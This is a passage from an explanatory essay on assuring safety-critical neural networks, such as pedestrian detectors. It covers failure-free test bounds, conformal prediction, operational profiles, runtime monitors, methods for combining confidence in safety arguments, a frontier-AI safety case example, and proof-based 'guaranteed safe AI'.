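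*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) suggests deriving the prior belief from development work, such as proofs that the network is robust. A team might, for example, be 90 per cent confident before any operation that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with that belief, so the team must justify the 90 per cent figure but does not have to specify the rest of the distribution.

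In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They reject the common reading that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They add that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifts to the test equipment and the oracle that judges each result. For example, if the oracle accepts any box drawn near a person in a wheelchair, running more tests won't reveal the problem.

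Redundancy might offer a way round these limits. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues propose it for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. Three subsystems must agree, or the train goes into a safe state. They calculate that this keeps the hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at speeds up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone.

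The calculation assumes that the subsystems fail independently. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 would both miss the same one only once in 100 million. But Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 wears dark clothes at night, and each detector misses 10 per cent of these people and nobody else. Each still misses one pedestrian in 10,000, but both miss the same one once in 100,000, a thousand times as often as independence would predict. Sensors of different types, such as a camera and a radar, would probably share fewer hard cases, but confirming a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ for the pair by testing alone would take about 300 million tests.

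### Adding the label errors

The formal proof about the pedestrian detector relied on the premise that labels cover pedestrians. A statistical version also relies on this premise but can allow for some labels that violate it. The following calculation is new and does not appear in Cheng and colleagues' paper.

Suppose that, on a random image from operation, the enlarged box fails to cover the label with probability at most ε, and the label fails to cover the pedestrian with probability at most η. Nobody labels images in operation, so "the label" here means the box that the annotators would have drawn. If neither error occurs, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian, because covering is transitive. Every failure therefore involves at least one of the two errors, and

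P(enlarged box misses part of the pedestrian) ≤ ε + η

This holds even if the two errors tend to occur together.

With 10,000 fresh images and no failures, ε is at most 0.030 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 audited labels and no errors, η is at most 0.299 per cent at the same confidence. Each bound has a 5 per cent risk of being wrong, so the confidence in both together is at least 90 per cent. The total is about 0.33 per cent, and nine tenths of it comes from the label audit:

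| Fresh images | Audited labels | ε | η | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.030% | 0.299% | 0.33% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.015% | 0.299% | 0.31% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.030% | 0.150% | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.06% |

Another 1,000 audits would nearly halve the bound, while another 10,000 test images would barely improve it. If auditors can establish the pedestrian's real position in all 10,000 test images, the team should compare the enlarged boxes with that position directly. This gives a bound of 0.03 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, with no second bound to add. Adding two bounds is useful when audits cost much more than labels.

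The audited labels must be a random sample from operational conditions, and the auditors must be able to recognise errors. If annotators and auditors both overlook people in dark doorways, the audit will not reveal those errors.

A bound of 0.33 per cent is also weak because it still allows one failure in about 300 pedestrians. The true rate may be far lower.

### Setting the enlargement factor from data

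All these bounds apply only to a detector that was finished before the tests began. They hold because a bad detector is unlikely to pass the tests. Cheng and colleagues chose their enlargement factors to fit the training images, so even the worst detector passes on those images, and its perfect score is no evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that gives a guarantee for a factor chosen from data. The team collects n fresh images that played no part in training, measures the width factor that each one needs, and stores the largest. The method assumes that these calibration images and the next image in operation are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. The largest of the n + 1 factors is then equally likely to belong to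 any of the images, so the next image needs more than the stored factor with probability at most

1 / (n + 1)

With 9,999 calibration images, this is one in 10,000. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on the quality of the network, though a worse network gets a larger factor.

If the team stores separate factors for width and height, each can be too small with probability 1/(n + 1), so the risk that at least one is too small is at most 2/(n + 1). Using the larger factor for both dimensions lowers this limit to 1/(n + 1) but makes the boxes larger.

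The figure of 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, and the actual set may be an unlucky one. A bound for the actual set comes from comparing the stored factor with the factor that exactly a share ε of all images exceed. The stored factor is the lower of the two only if all n calibration images fell in the other 1 − ε, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. So 29,956 calibration images give 95 per cent confidence that at most one image in 10,000 needs more than the stored factor. Tests without failure require the same number of images, but here the bound comes from the way the team chose the factor, not from the detector's success on those images. The bound no longer applies if the team also used these images to choose between several networks.

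Conformal prediction cannot compensate when the detector draws no box around a pedestrian. Such a pedestrian needs an infinite factor, so a single one in the calibration set makes the largest factor infinite. The team can ignore the m largest factors, but the upper bound on the failure probability then rises to (m + 1)/(n + 1). If the detector draws no box for 120 of 9,999 calibration pedestrians, the lowest bound available with a finite factor is 1.21 per cent.

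### Weighting failures by the operational profile

Random draws from operation are hard to get before a system is in use. A team can instead weight its test results by how often each condition occurs in operation, as in the night-image example. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do the same for classifiers, with a large number of very small regions called cells:

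λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell. The probabilities Opᵢ make up the *operational profile*. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from collected data how often operation produces inputs in each cell.
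3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the misclassifications.
4. Multiply, add, and combine the uncertainties of the estimates.

Proofs can replace some of the sampling in the third step. If a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout 80 per cent of a cell, and inputs are spread evenly over the cell, then λᵢ is at most 0.2. The operational profile determines how much the proof matters.

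Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions, including that the collected data represent operational use and that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. Another is that the network is better than random guessing in every cell. The method relies on this when a cell has no data, taking the network's most frequent answer there as the correct label.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated failure probability was 0.49 per cent, while the network's error on ordinary test data was 1.8 per cent. On a second, sparser dataset, the figures were 0.83 and 8 per cent. The researchers take the lower figures as a sign that the network is robust. But if the data are representative of operation, the test error estimates the same probability, so the two results should roughly agree. The rule for cells without data may explain part of the gap, because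 where the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method takes its wrong answer as the correct label and counts no errors.

The published upper limits also look too low. For the first dataset, the table gives a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5 per cent upper limit of 0.004899, but the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.0088. The printed limit would be right if the column headed "variance" contained standard deviations.

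For images, there are far too many cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile for the compressed images, and test a random sample of cells. This also assumes that the compression keeps everything relevant to how often an image occurs.

The method can still show trade-offs that a single score would not. Dong and colleagues trained a ground robot's sign detector to resist small changes to its images. This lowered its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they estimated that the loss could outweigh the gain in robustness.

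### Machine-checked generalisation bounds

The theorems behind statistical guarantees are mathematics, so a theorem prover can check them. A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a learned function can perform on new data than on the data that shaped it. One of the simplest applies when training chooses among N possible networks using n independent examples. With confidence 1 − δ, whichever network training chooses satisfies

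true error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The term ln N is the price of choosing the network after seeing the data.

In 2019, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart proved generalisation bounds in the interactive prover Coq and applied them to small networks that recognise handwritten characters. More general theorems followed in Lean. In 2025, Sho Sonoda and others proved a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. In 2026, Yuanhe Zhang and others published a larger Lean library of statistical learning theory.

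A checked bound can still be useless in practice. For a network with a million 8-bit weights, N is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. With 100,000 training images, the formula adds about 5.3 to the training error, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the added term to 0.01 would take about 28 billion images. Even for a tiny network with 1,000 such weights, the formula adds 17 percentage points with 100,000 images. More refined theorems replace ln N with quantities that can be much smaller, but for large networks the resulting bounds are often still far looser than those from a test on fresh data.

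If the team settles on one network before testing it on 100,000 fresh images, N is 1 and ln N is 0. The formula then adds 0.4 percentage points to the measured error, at 95 per cent confidence. If the test produces no failures, the earlier bound gives a failure probability of at most 0.003 per cent. A safety case should therefore normally use the test result.

A theorem prover can also check the derivation of the test bound. This can catch a wrong constant or a forgotten condition in the mathematics, but it does not make the bound tighter. The proof assumes that the images are independent, so it will still pass the check if they all come from the same drive.

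### A network with a runtime monitor

Bensalem and colleagues recommend statistical guarantees in place of unattainable proofs. They propose first analysing and testing the whole system, largely in simulation, and then analysing the learned component separately. Statistical guarantees for the component are meant to be used in the formulas about the system. A guarantee can concern the current image or all possible next images. The second type is enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system.

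They doubt that such a guarantee is possible for a network alone, so they combine it with a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks each input during operation and warns when the network's decision may be wrong. To build the monitor, they record the network's internal values for many known inputs, group similar ones, and enclose each group in a box in the space of those values rather than in the image. During operation, the monitor accepts a decision if the internal values fall in a box of correct decisions and rejects it if they fall in a box of errors.

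One of the proposal's two guarantees limits the error probability within each box, and the other concerns how likely a future input is to fall into one of the boxes. A safety case needs a single limit on the error probability in operation, but Bensalem and colleagues leave the combination of the two guarantees "to be analytically derived as future work".

Bounds for individual boxes are hard to combine. If each of 1,000 boxes has its own bound at 95 per cent confidence, about 50 of those bounds could be wrong. To have 95 per cent confidence in all of them at once, the team would need 99.995 per cent confidence in each. Limiting the error probability in each box to one in 1,000 would then take about 9,900 samples per box without an error, or nearly 10 million in total. These must be fresh samples, because the ones used to draw a box were selected for being correct and so cannot test it.

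The team can get a single number more simply by finishing the network and the monitor, then testing them together, unchanged, on fresh inputs. A test counts as a failure if the monitor accepts a wrong output. After 29,956 tests without a failure, the team has 95 per cent confidence that the pair fails on at most one input in 10,000. The result gives no information about individual boxes, but the safety claim doesn't need any.

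A monitor that rejects everything would also pass, so the team has to measure the rejection rate too. The car also needs a safe response to a rejection. If the monitor checks ten images per second and rejects one in 100, the car has to handle a rejection every ten seconds on average, and it cannot brake hard each time.

### When the environment changes

All these guarantees describe the conditions that produced the data, and each has its own way of failing when those conditions change:

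| Guarantee | What has to stay the same | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from tests without failure | The mix of inputs and the detector's failure rate on each type | All the tests took place in summer, and winter begins. |
| Conformal enlargement factor | The distribution of the factors that images need | A workshop refits the camera at a slightly different angle. |
| Sum over weighted cells | The operational profile and the failure rate in each cell | The car moves to a city with more night traffic. |
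| Generalisation bound | The source of training data and operational data | Riders on electric scooters appear in the streets. |
| Tested network and monitor | The rate at which the monitor accepts wrong outputs | A new type of street lamp makes some pedestrians look like background. |

The damage can be large even if the change is small. Suppose a share q of inputs is of a kind that never occurred in the tests. The failure probability can then be as high as

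(1 − q)ε + q

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and q = 1 per cent, this is just over 1 per cent, about a hundred times the original limit. A higher confidence level would not help, because it accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

Zhao and colleagues state the corresponding assumption for their method as "a frozen system in an unchanging environment". Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between environments. If only the operational profile shifts, as when night driving becomes more common, the team can update the weights in the sum over cells and keep the measured failure rates. But if no riders on electric scooters appeared in the data, the team has no failure rate to use for them.

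Monitoring can detect a change in anything the car measures. If 5 per cent of the test images showed night scenes and 40 of the last 100 images in operation do, the mix has clearly changed. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses such measurements for a car that parks itself. It identifies conditions that could contribute to an accident, such as rain, fog and poor light, and connects them in a Bayesian network, a model of how each condition affects the probability of correct detection. During operation, the network uses the car's current measurements to update the confidence in its object detector and gives the uncertainty of that estimate.

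This works only if the limits of the operational domain are right. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine those limits with rules learned from simulated drives, but two rules in their printed example conflict. In certain light and visibility conditions, one rule places every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain. In the same conditions, the other places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rainfall is at most 1.84 centimetres per hour. At 60 km/h in dry weather, both rules apply and contradict each other. A theorem prover would find this immediately, because the rules are already formulas about numbers.

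A monitor cannot detect a failure that does not affect what it measures. If the network gives a pedestrian in a grey coat the same internal values as an empty wall, a monitor based on those values will accept the output "no pedestrian". In operation, the car has no labels to check the output against. A radar might report an object where the camera network draws no box, but this helps only with pedestrians that the radar detects.

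Detecting a higher failure rate by counting failures takes time, even if someone labels every image afterwards, and the car may hit someone before the change is detected. If a camera update raises the failure probability from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the first failure will occur after 1,000 inputs on average, and a single failure is weak evidence that the rate has changed.

The monitor's reliability also needs evidence. A team can collect images of fog and measure how often the monitor recognises it. The team has no comparable way to measure how often the monitor will recognise changes nobody has thought of, because it cannot collect a sample of them.

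## How much confidence the whole argument gives

After all the proofs, tests and audits, a team still has some doubt about each premise, and whoever approves the car will want to know how much doubt that leaves about the conclusion. Several methods calculate this from the doubts about the premises, but most give a number even when the argument has a gap.

### Dempster's rule and the missing premise

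Cheng and colleagues use their own pedestrian argument to show the problem. Suppose a team is 100 per cent confident that the training data represent the operational domain (E1) and that the enlarged boxes cover the labels (E2). If the team combines the two with Dempster's rule, it may conclude with 100 per cent confidence that the boxes cover the pedestrians (G1). But G1 does not follow without the further premise that the labels cover the pedestrians (E3).

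Dempster's rule belongs to Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. Suppose one reviewer puts 80 per cent on "the labels are good" and leaves 20 per cent uncommitted. A second reviewer, working independently, puts 50 per cent on "good" and leaves 50 per cent uncommitted. The rule multiplies each part of one opinion by each part of the other and assigns the product to whatever the two parts have in common:

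| First reviewer | Second reviewer | Product | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 0.8 | Good, 0.5 | 0.40 | Good |
| Good, 0.8 | Uncommitted, 0.5 | 0.40 | Good |
| Uncommitted, 0.2 | Good, 0.5 | 0.10 | Good |
| Uncommitted, 0.2 | Uncommitted, 0.5 | 0.10 | Uncommitted |

The combined belief that the labels are good is 90 per cent. If the second reviewer had put the 50 per cent on "bad", the product in the first row, 0.40, would combine "good" with "bad", which is a contradiction. Dempster's rule discards that 0.40 and scales up the rest, which gives 67 per cent for "good", 17 per cent for "bad" and 17 per cent uncommitted. Yager's rule instead adds the 0.40 to the uncommitted part.

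E1 and E2 are different statements, so the calculation also needs a belief that the two together imply G1. If the team believes E1 to 90 per cent and E2 to 80 per cent, and is certain of the implication, the belief in G1 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent, with 28 per cent uncommitted. Full belief in both gives 100 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the team should not be certain of the implication, which is false if the labels cover only heads and torsos. This mistake is easy to make in a GSN diagram because the implication appears as an arrow, and the team doesn't have to state how confident they are in it.

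### What the upper bound limits

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the result of such a combination is only an upper bound. This is true of the support that the argument gives G1. If the team adds E3 with a belief of 60 per cent, the support falls from 72 to 43 per cent, and any further premise can only lower it. The bound also assumes that the beliefs are independent. If E1 and E2 tend to be true together, the support from those two could be as high as 80 per cent.

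The result does not limit the probability that G1 is true, because a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, a label may leave out a pedestrian's hand while the enlarged box still covers it. E1 is an extreme case because it implies that the car will never record a new image. Any sensible degree of belief in E1 is therefore close to zero, and so is the argument's support for G1, even though the detector may be excellent.

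Someone who has to approve the car needs a lower bound on confidence, because an upper bound such as "at most 72 per cent" is compatible with no confidence at all. Establishing a lower bound requires a valid argument.

### What a valid argument guarantees

The *doubt* in a statement is the probability that it is false. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that the doubt in the conclusion of a valid argument is at most the sum of the doubts in its premises. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, lists this result, under the name "uncertainty accumulation", as one way to measure the strength of a safety case. The proof takes two lines:

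1. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, because the argument is valid.
2. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false.

If two premises have doubts of 5 and 2 per cent, the doubt in the conclusion is at most 7 per cent, so the confidence is at least 93 per cent. This holds even if the premises are not independent. If they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1 per cent, which is only slightly higher. The sum ε + η for test errors and label errors came from applying the same reasoning to a random image.

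Suppose that the 5 per cent is the doubt in E1′, the weaker version of the generalisation premise, and the 2 per cent is the doubt in E2. The sum is still 7 per cent, but it does not limit the doubt in G1, because without E3 both premises can be true while G1 is false. Once the team adds E3 and proves from a definition that covering is transitive, the argument is valid and the bound applies. If the doubt in E3 is 30 per cent, the bound is 37 per cent. The theorem prover does not supply these percentages, but it checks that the argument is valid, which the bound requires.

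The bound can also expose incoherent estimates. If several premises contradict each other, at least one of them is false, so their doubts must add up to at least 100 per cent. An engineer who is certain that the car will record new images therefore cannot coherently put the doubt in the original E1 at only 5 per cent.

Rushby argues that a team cannot estimate the doubt due to a missing premise and add it to the sum, because a team that knew anything about the premise should have included it in the argument. The team must therefore be ignorant of the premise and have no basis for an estimate. That seems right for a particular premise, but an authority could still count how often reviewers find omissions. The five omissions of key evidence in the review that Graydon cited suggest that the doubt is not negligible.

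### Hundreds of small doubts

Suppose a full safety case is valid and has 300 premises, each with a doubt of 1 per cent. The doubts add up to 300 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even if the premises are independent, the probability that all are true is only 4.9 per cent. For the total doubt to stay below 5 per cent, the average doubt per premise must be below one in 6,000.

Such an estimate seems hard to justify. Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, cites abundant evidence of inaccurate expert judgement. Even people trained in probability make serious mistakes when they rely on intuition instead of explicit calculation. People seem to do much better when they can count events, but nobody has 6,000 similar projects in which to count how often a hazard analysis found every hazard.

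The calculation also makes a more thorough argument look less certain. If a team splits a vague premise with a doubt of 5 per cent into ten precise ones with a doubt of 1 per cent each, the calculated doubt doubles, even though reviewers can now check the argument more easily. Proof helps because a premise that the team can derive from definitions, such as the transitivity of covering, adds almost no doubt, but the premises about data, labels and streets still add to the total.

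### Possible perfection

Doubts of a few per cent overwhelm a claim about rare failures. Suppose an assessor has a doubt of 5 per cent in the claim that a detector's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. If the claim is false, the detector might fail on every input. In the worst case, the assessor's probability of a failure on the next input is therefore

0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 ≈ 5.01%

which is about 500 times the claimed figure.

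Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found an arrangement in which a proof can do much more for a reliability claim. They consider a safety system with two channels, A and B, either of which can bring about a safe state. A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability pA. B is so simple that it may be *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail however long it operates. If pB is the probability that B is not perfect, then

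P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so, given pA and pB, it is independent of whether A fails on a particular demand. This justifies multiplying pA by pB.

Two ordinary channels share hard cases, so their failure probabilities cannot be multiplied in this way. The probability that both fail is the product plus the covariance of the two channels' difficulties. For the two detectors that both struggle with dark clothes at night, the product is 10⁻⁸ but the covariance is nearly 10⁻⁵.

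In practice, nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails a test, for example, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby collect such shared doubts in a separate number C, and assume that the system always fails if a shared fault exists:

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ C + PA × PB

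PA and PB are now the assessor's own probabilities that A fails and that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible, conservative value for C, and consider it feasible to support values of PA down to about 10⁻⁴ by testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that B is perfect, the bound is

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is about nine times better than A alone. Raising the confidence in B to 99.9 per cent would reduce the bound only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because most of the remainder comes from C. A better proof of B's code does not reduce C, since the proof cannot show that the engineers understood the hazard.

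The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary channel had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was completely correct, so the channel was required to have a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand. The secondary channel was hard-wired and far simpler.

A proof of correctness, together with tests and a review of the specification, is evidence that lowers PB, but it does not establish perfection because the specification may be wrong. If a test or proof attempt reveals a fault in B, the team can no longer claim that B is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby require them to replace the whole channel.

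*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* mentions another use for this probability, assessing the chance that a single system never fails in its lifetime. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a system is perfect can be at least 99 per cent sure that it will never fail, however many inputs it receives. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per input, the chance of avoiding failure falls as inputs accumulate.

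### Whether a network or its monitor can qualify

A pedestrian detector cannot serve as B. It lacks a specification, which is one of the reasons Bensalem and colleagues give against provable guarantees for neural networks. Also, once testers have seen the detector miss a pedestrian it should have found, they know that it is imperfect, so PB is 1 and the bound is no better than for A alone. A network can serve as A, because A only needs a measured failure probability.

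Suppose B is a simple monitor, a short program that brakes whenever a radar reports an object within stopping distance. A team could prove the program correct, but perfection in Littlewood and Rushby's sense applies to the whole channel, including the design of its sensors. If the radar cannot detect one pedestrian in 1,000, PB is again 1, even with the proof. The two channels together may still be much safer than the camera alone, but to show this, the team has to measure how often both miss the same pedestrian.

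A monitor that checks the network's internal values has the same difficulty as the network, because nobody can specify exactly which values accompany a wrong output.

A proved monitor has a better chance when the hazard is a measurable quantity. For example, a speed limiter on a delivery robot could cut the power whenever the wheels turn faster than 6 km/h. The requirement fits on one line, and the limiter reduces the danger when the robot misses a pedestrian, without having to detect anyone itself. Its design still has to handle bad sensor readings. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident in which the software used a poor algorithm to filter spikes in data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow. They note that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts have backups.

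A second channel also adds its own failures. Whenever the radar program brakes for a drain cover, it creates a risk that the camera system alone would not have created. Littlewood and Rushby analyse these unwanted activations separately.

### Graydon and Holloway's tests

Most safety arguments are not about systems with two such channels, so researchers have proposed methods for calculating the confidence in any argument. Some use Dempster-Shafer theory, and others use Bayesian networks. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined these proposals. According to Rushby, they changed details in examples published by the proponents of 12 methods and showed that every method could give implausible results.

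Graydon and Holloway also found that proponents usually present an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, rather than test their methods in controlled experiments or against historical cases. The two researchers knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when safety practitioners used it.

According to Rushby, all these methods treat a safety case as a pile of evidence and ignore the logic that connects it. The pedestrian argument is consistent with this, because the calculation gives 100 per cent for G1 even though E3 is missing. Changed examples show that a method can fail, though not how often it would fail on real safety cases. But those who recommend a method are responsible for providing evidence of how often it fails.

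If the argument is valid and the estimates for the premises are right, adding the doubts about the premises never overstates confidence in the conclusion. But it can understate that confidence so far that the result is useless, as with the 300 premises.

### Probabilities in Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, the method with side claims and defeaters, reviewers must accept the argument as logically sound before assessors assign probabilities, which express the assessors' own degree of belief. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) starts with the evidence and separates what the team measured from what the team wants to conclude. For example, the team may have measured how much of the code its tests reached, and want to conclude that the program contains no unreachable code. The assessor estimates the probability of the conclusion given the measurement.

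Assessors also ask how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. In one of Rushby's examples, a correct system always passes its tests and an incorrect one passes 5 per cent of the time, if the oracle that judges the results is correct. If the oracle is bad, a correct system passes 50 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 30 per cent. For an assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident that the system is correct, a pass raises that confidence to 95 per cent with a correct oracle but only to about 63 per cent with a bad one.

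The assessor then works up through the argument. If confidence is 80 per cent in a subclaim and 90 per cent in the side claim, and the factor for the inference is 0.95, then confidence in the claim above is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 68.4 per cent.

For claims with several subclaims, Assurance 2.0 used to multiply the confidences or add the doubts. Its developers did not intend the results for overall decisions. In the slides *Confidence Measures*, they recommend them for finding weak parts of an argument and comparing different versions. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending both calculations for general use, because the confidence in the top claim always came out very low and hardly depended on the structure of the argument. Their new formulas depend on why the claim has several subclaims:

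| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each supports the whole claim independently. | Multiply the doubts. | Doubts of 5% and 10% give a doubt of 0.5%. |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk. | Take the weighted average of the confidences. | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5%. |
| One covers everything that the other covers. | Take the higher confidence. | 95% and 90% give 95%. |

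The assessor multiplies the result by the confidence in the side claim. In the first example, testing and static analysis together give 99.5 per cent confidence that no code is unreachable. If the assessor is only 90 per cent confident that the two methods are different enough, the overall figure falls to 89.5 per cent. This is less than the 95 per cent for testing alone, although adding static analysis cannot have made the claim less credible.

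The weighted average suits a claim about a single occasion on which only one of the three situations arises, but a car will meet all three over its lifetime. If the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car always handles the third situation, their confidence that it always handles all three cannot exceed 80 per cent, because the probability that several claims are all true is never higher than that of the least probable one.

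An average can also hide a neglected hazard. If a case covers 100 equally weighted hazards, with 99 per cent confidence about 99 of them and none about the last, the average is still about 98 per cent. Reviewers who apply Assurance 2.0 properly would reject this case before calculating anything, because one claim has no support. Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that their method is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, and this logical check is its main protection. The older formulas also protected against such errors by erring on the low side, but the new ones partly give up this safeguard.

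### A trial on frontier AI

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the older formulas on part of a hypothetical safety case about an advanced AI model that criminals might use for cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
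- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day after the safety claim becomes false.

A side claim is that these steps follow each other without delay. Each subclaim also has a side claim about its evidence, so the calculation needs seven probabilities. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the subclaims probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent, given their evidence. They got an overall confidence of 20 per cent by multiplying all seven probabilities, and 0 by adding the doubts.

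For overall confidence to reach 95 per cent, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3 per cent with either formula. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, particularly for judgements about future events. The fragment is also only a small part of a full safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby still consider the older formulas appropriate for this example. Detection, revision and shutdown all have to succeed, so doubts about them do accumulate.

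Only the multiplication formula assumes independent claims, although Barrett and colleagues state that both formulas do. The difference matters here because, as they point out, the same staff and budget may support all three steps, so a staff shortage could delay all of them. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 would still give a correct lower bound on confidence.

Barrett and colleagues propose using language models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities. Other people can repeat this procedure more easily than a meeting of experts, but a repeatable estimate can still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues found credible estimates hard to obtain, though they think producing them improves the safety case.

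Practitioners seem even less convinced. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no opinion or were unclear, and one was positive. Some doubted that a single number could reliably represent qualitative evidence. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully estimate the probabilities the networks require. At most two of the 19 said they used Assurance 2.0 to gain confidence. The interviewees relied mainly on peer review, the search for defeaters and checklists. The interviews show which methods these people trust, but not whether their reviews find more errors than a calculation would.

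Strigini warns that even results known to be untrustworthy affect decisions. A manager who has seen "93 per cent" may keep it in mind after the engineers have withdrawn it. A team that reports such a figure should therefore list beside it each premise and the amount of doubt about it, so that the manager can see, for example, that five of the seven percentage points of doubt come from the generalisation premise.

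## Proof-based safety arguments for general-purpose AI models

The pedestrian detector has one task, so a single formula can specify the requirements for its boxes. A large language model may translate a program, explain a medicine leaflet and book a flight, and no single formula describes acceptable behaviour in all three tasks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending proof to such systems by checking what effects their outputs would have in the world. It is a position paper that sets out a research programme and does not present a working system.

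### Three parts and the premises behind them

A guaranteed safe AI system, by their definition, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world around it.
- The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or it limits the probability that the system does not.

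The network verifiers described earlier relate a network's inputs to its outputs. But safety usually depends on outcomes, and the same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so a safety proof also needs a world model.

Without the probabilities, the argument for a single output *a* comes down to three premises:

W: ∀o: Happens(a, o) → Model(a, o)

V: ∀o: Model(a, o) → Spec(o)

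S: ∀o: Spec(o) → Acceptable(o)

Happens(a, o) means that outcome o could really follow from a, and Model(a, o) means that the world model allows for it. Together, the premises imply that every outcome that could really follow from a is acceptable. A theorem prover can establish V, but not W or S, which connect the mathematics to the real world.

Suppose a city asks a language model to write the control program for the traffic-light junction. The world model contains the junction plan and the behaviour of the lamps, and the specification forbids two crossing streams of traffic from both having a green light for longer than 0.3 seconds. The proof of V is still correct if the plan omits the new cycle lane, which makes W false, or if 0.3 seconds is too long for fast cyclists, which makes S false.

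The argument also assumes that nothing takes effect without the verifier's approval. If the language model can send emails as well as write the program, the proof about the program does not cover the emails.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | A weak version | A stronger version | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
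| Specification | Plain English, interpreted by another AI system | Hand-written formulas for a few limited properties | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Ad hoc testing | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A high grade in one area of work cannot make up for a low grade in another. Even a flawless proof about an uninspected simulator applies only to that simulator, as with the generated runway pictures in the TaxiNet study.

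### Whether an adequate world model is possible

Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever happened before, then a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ
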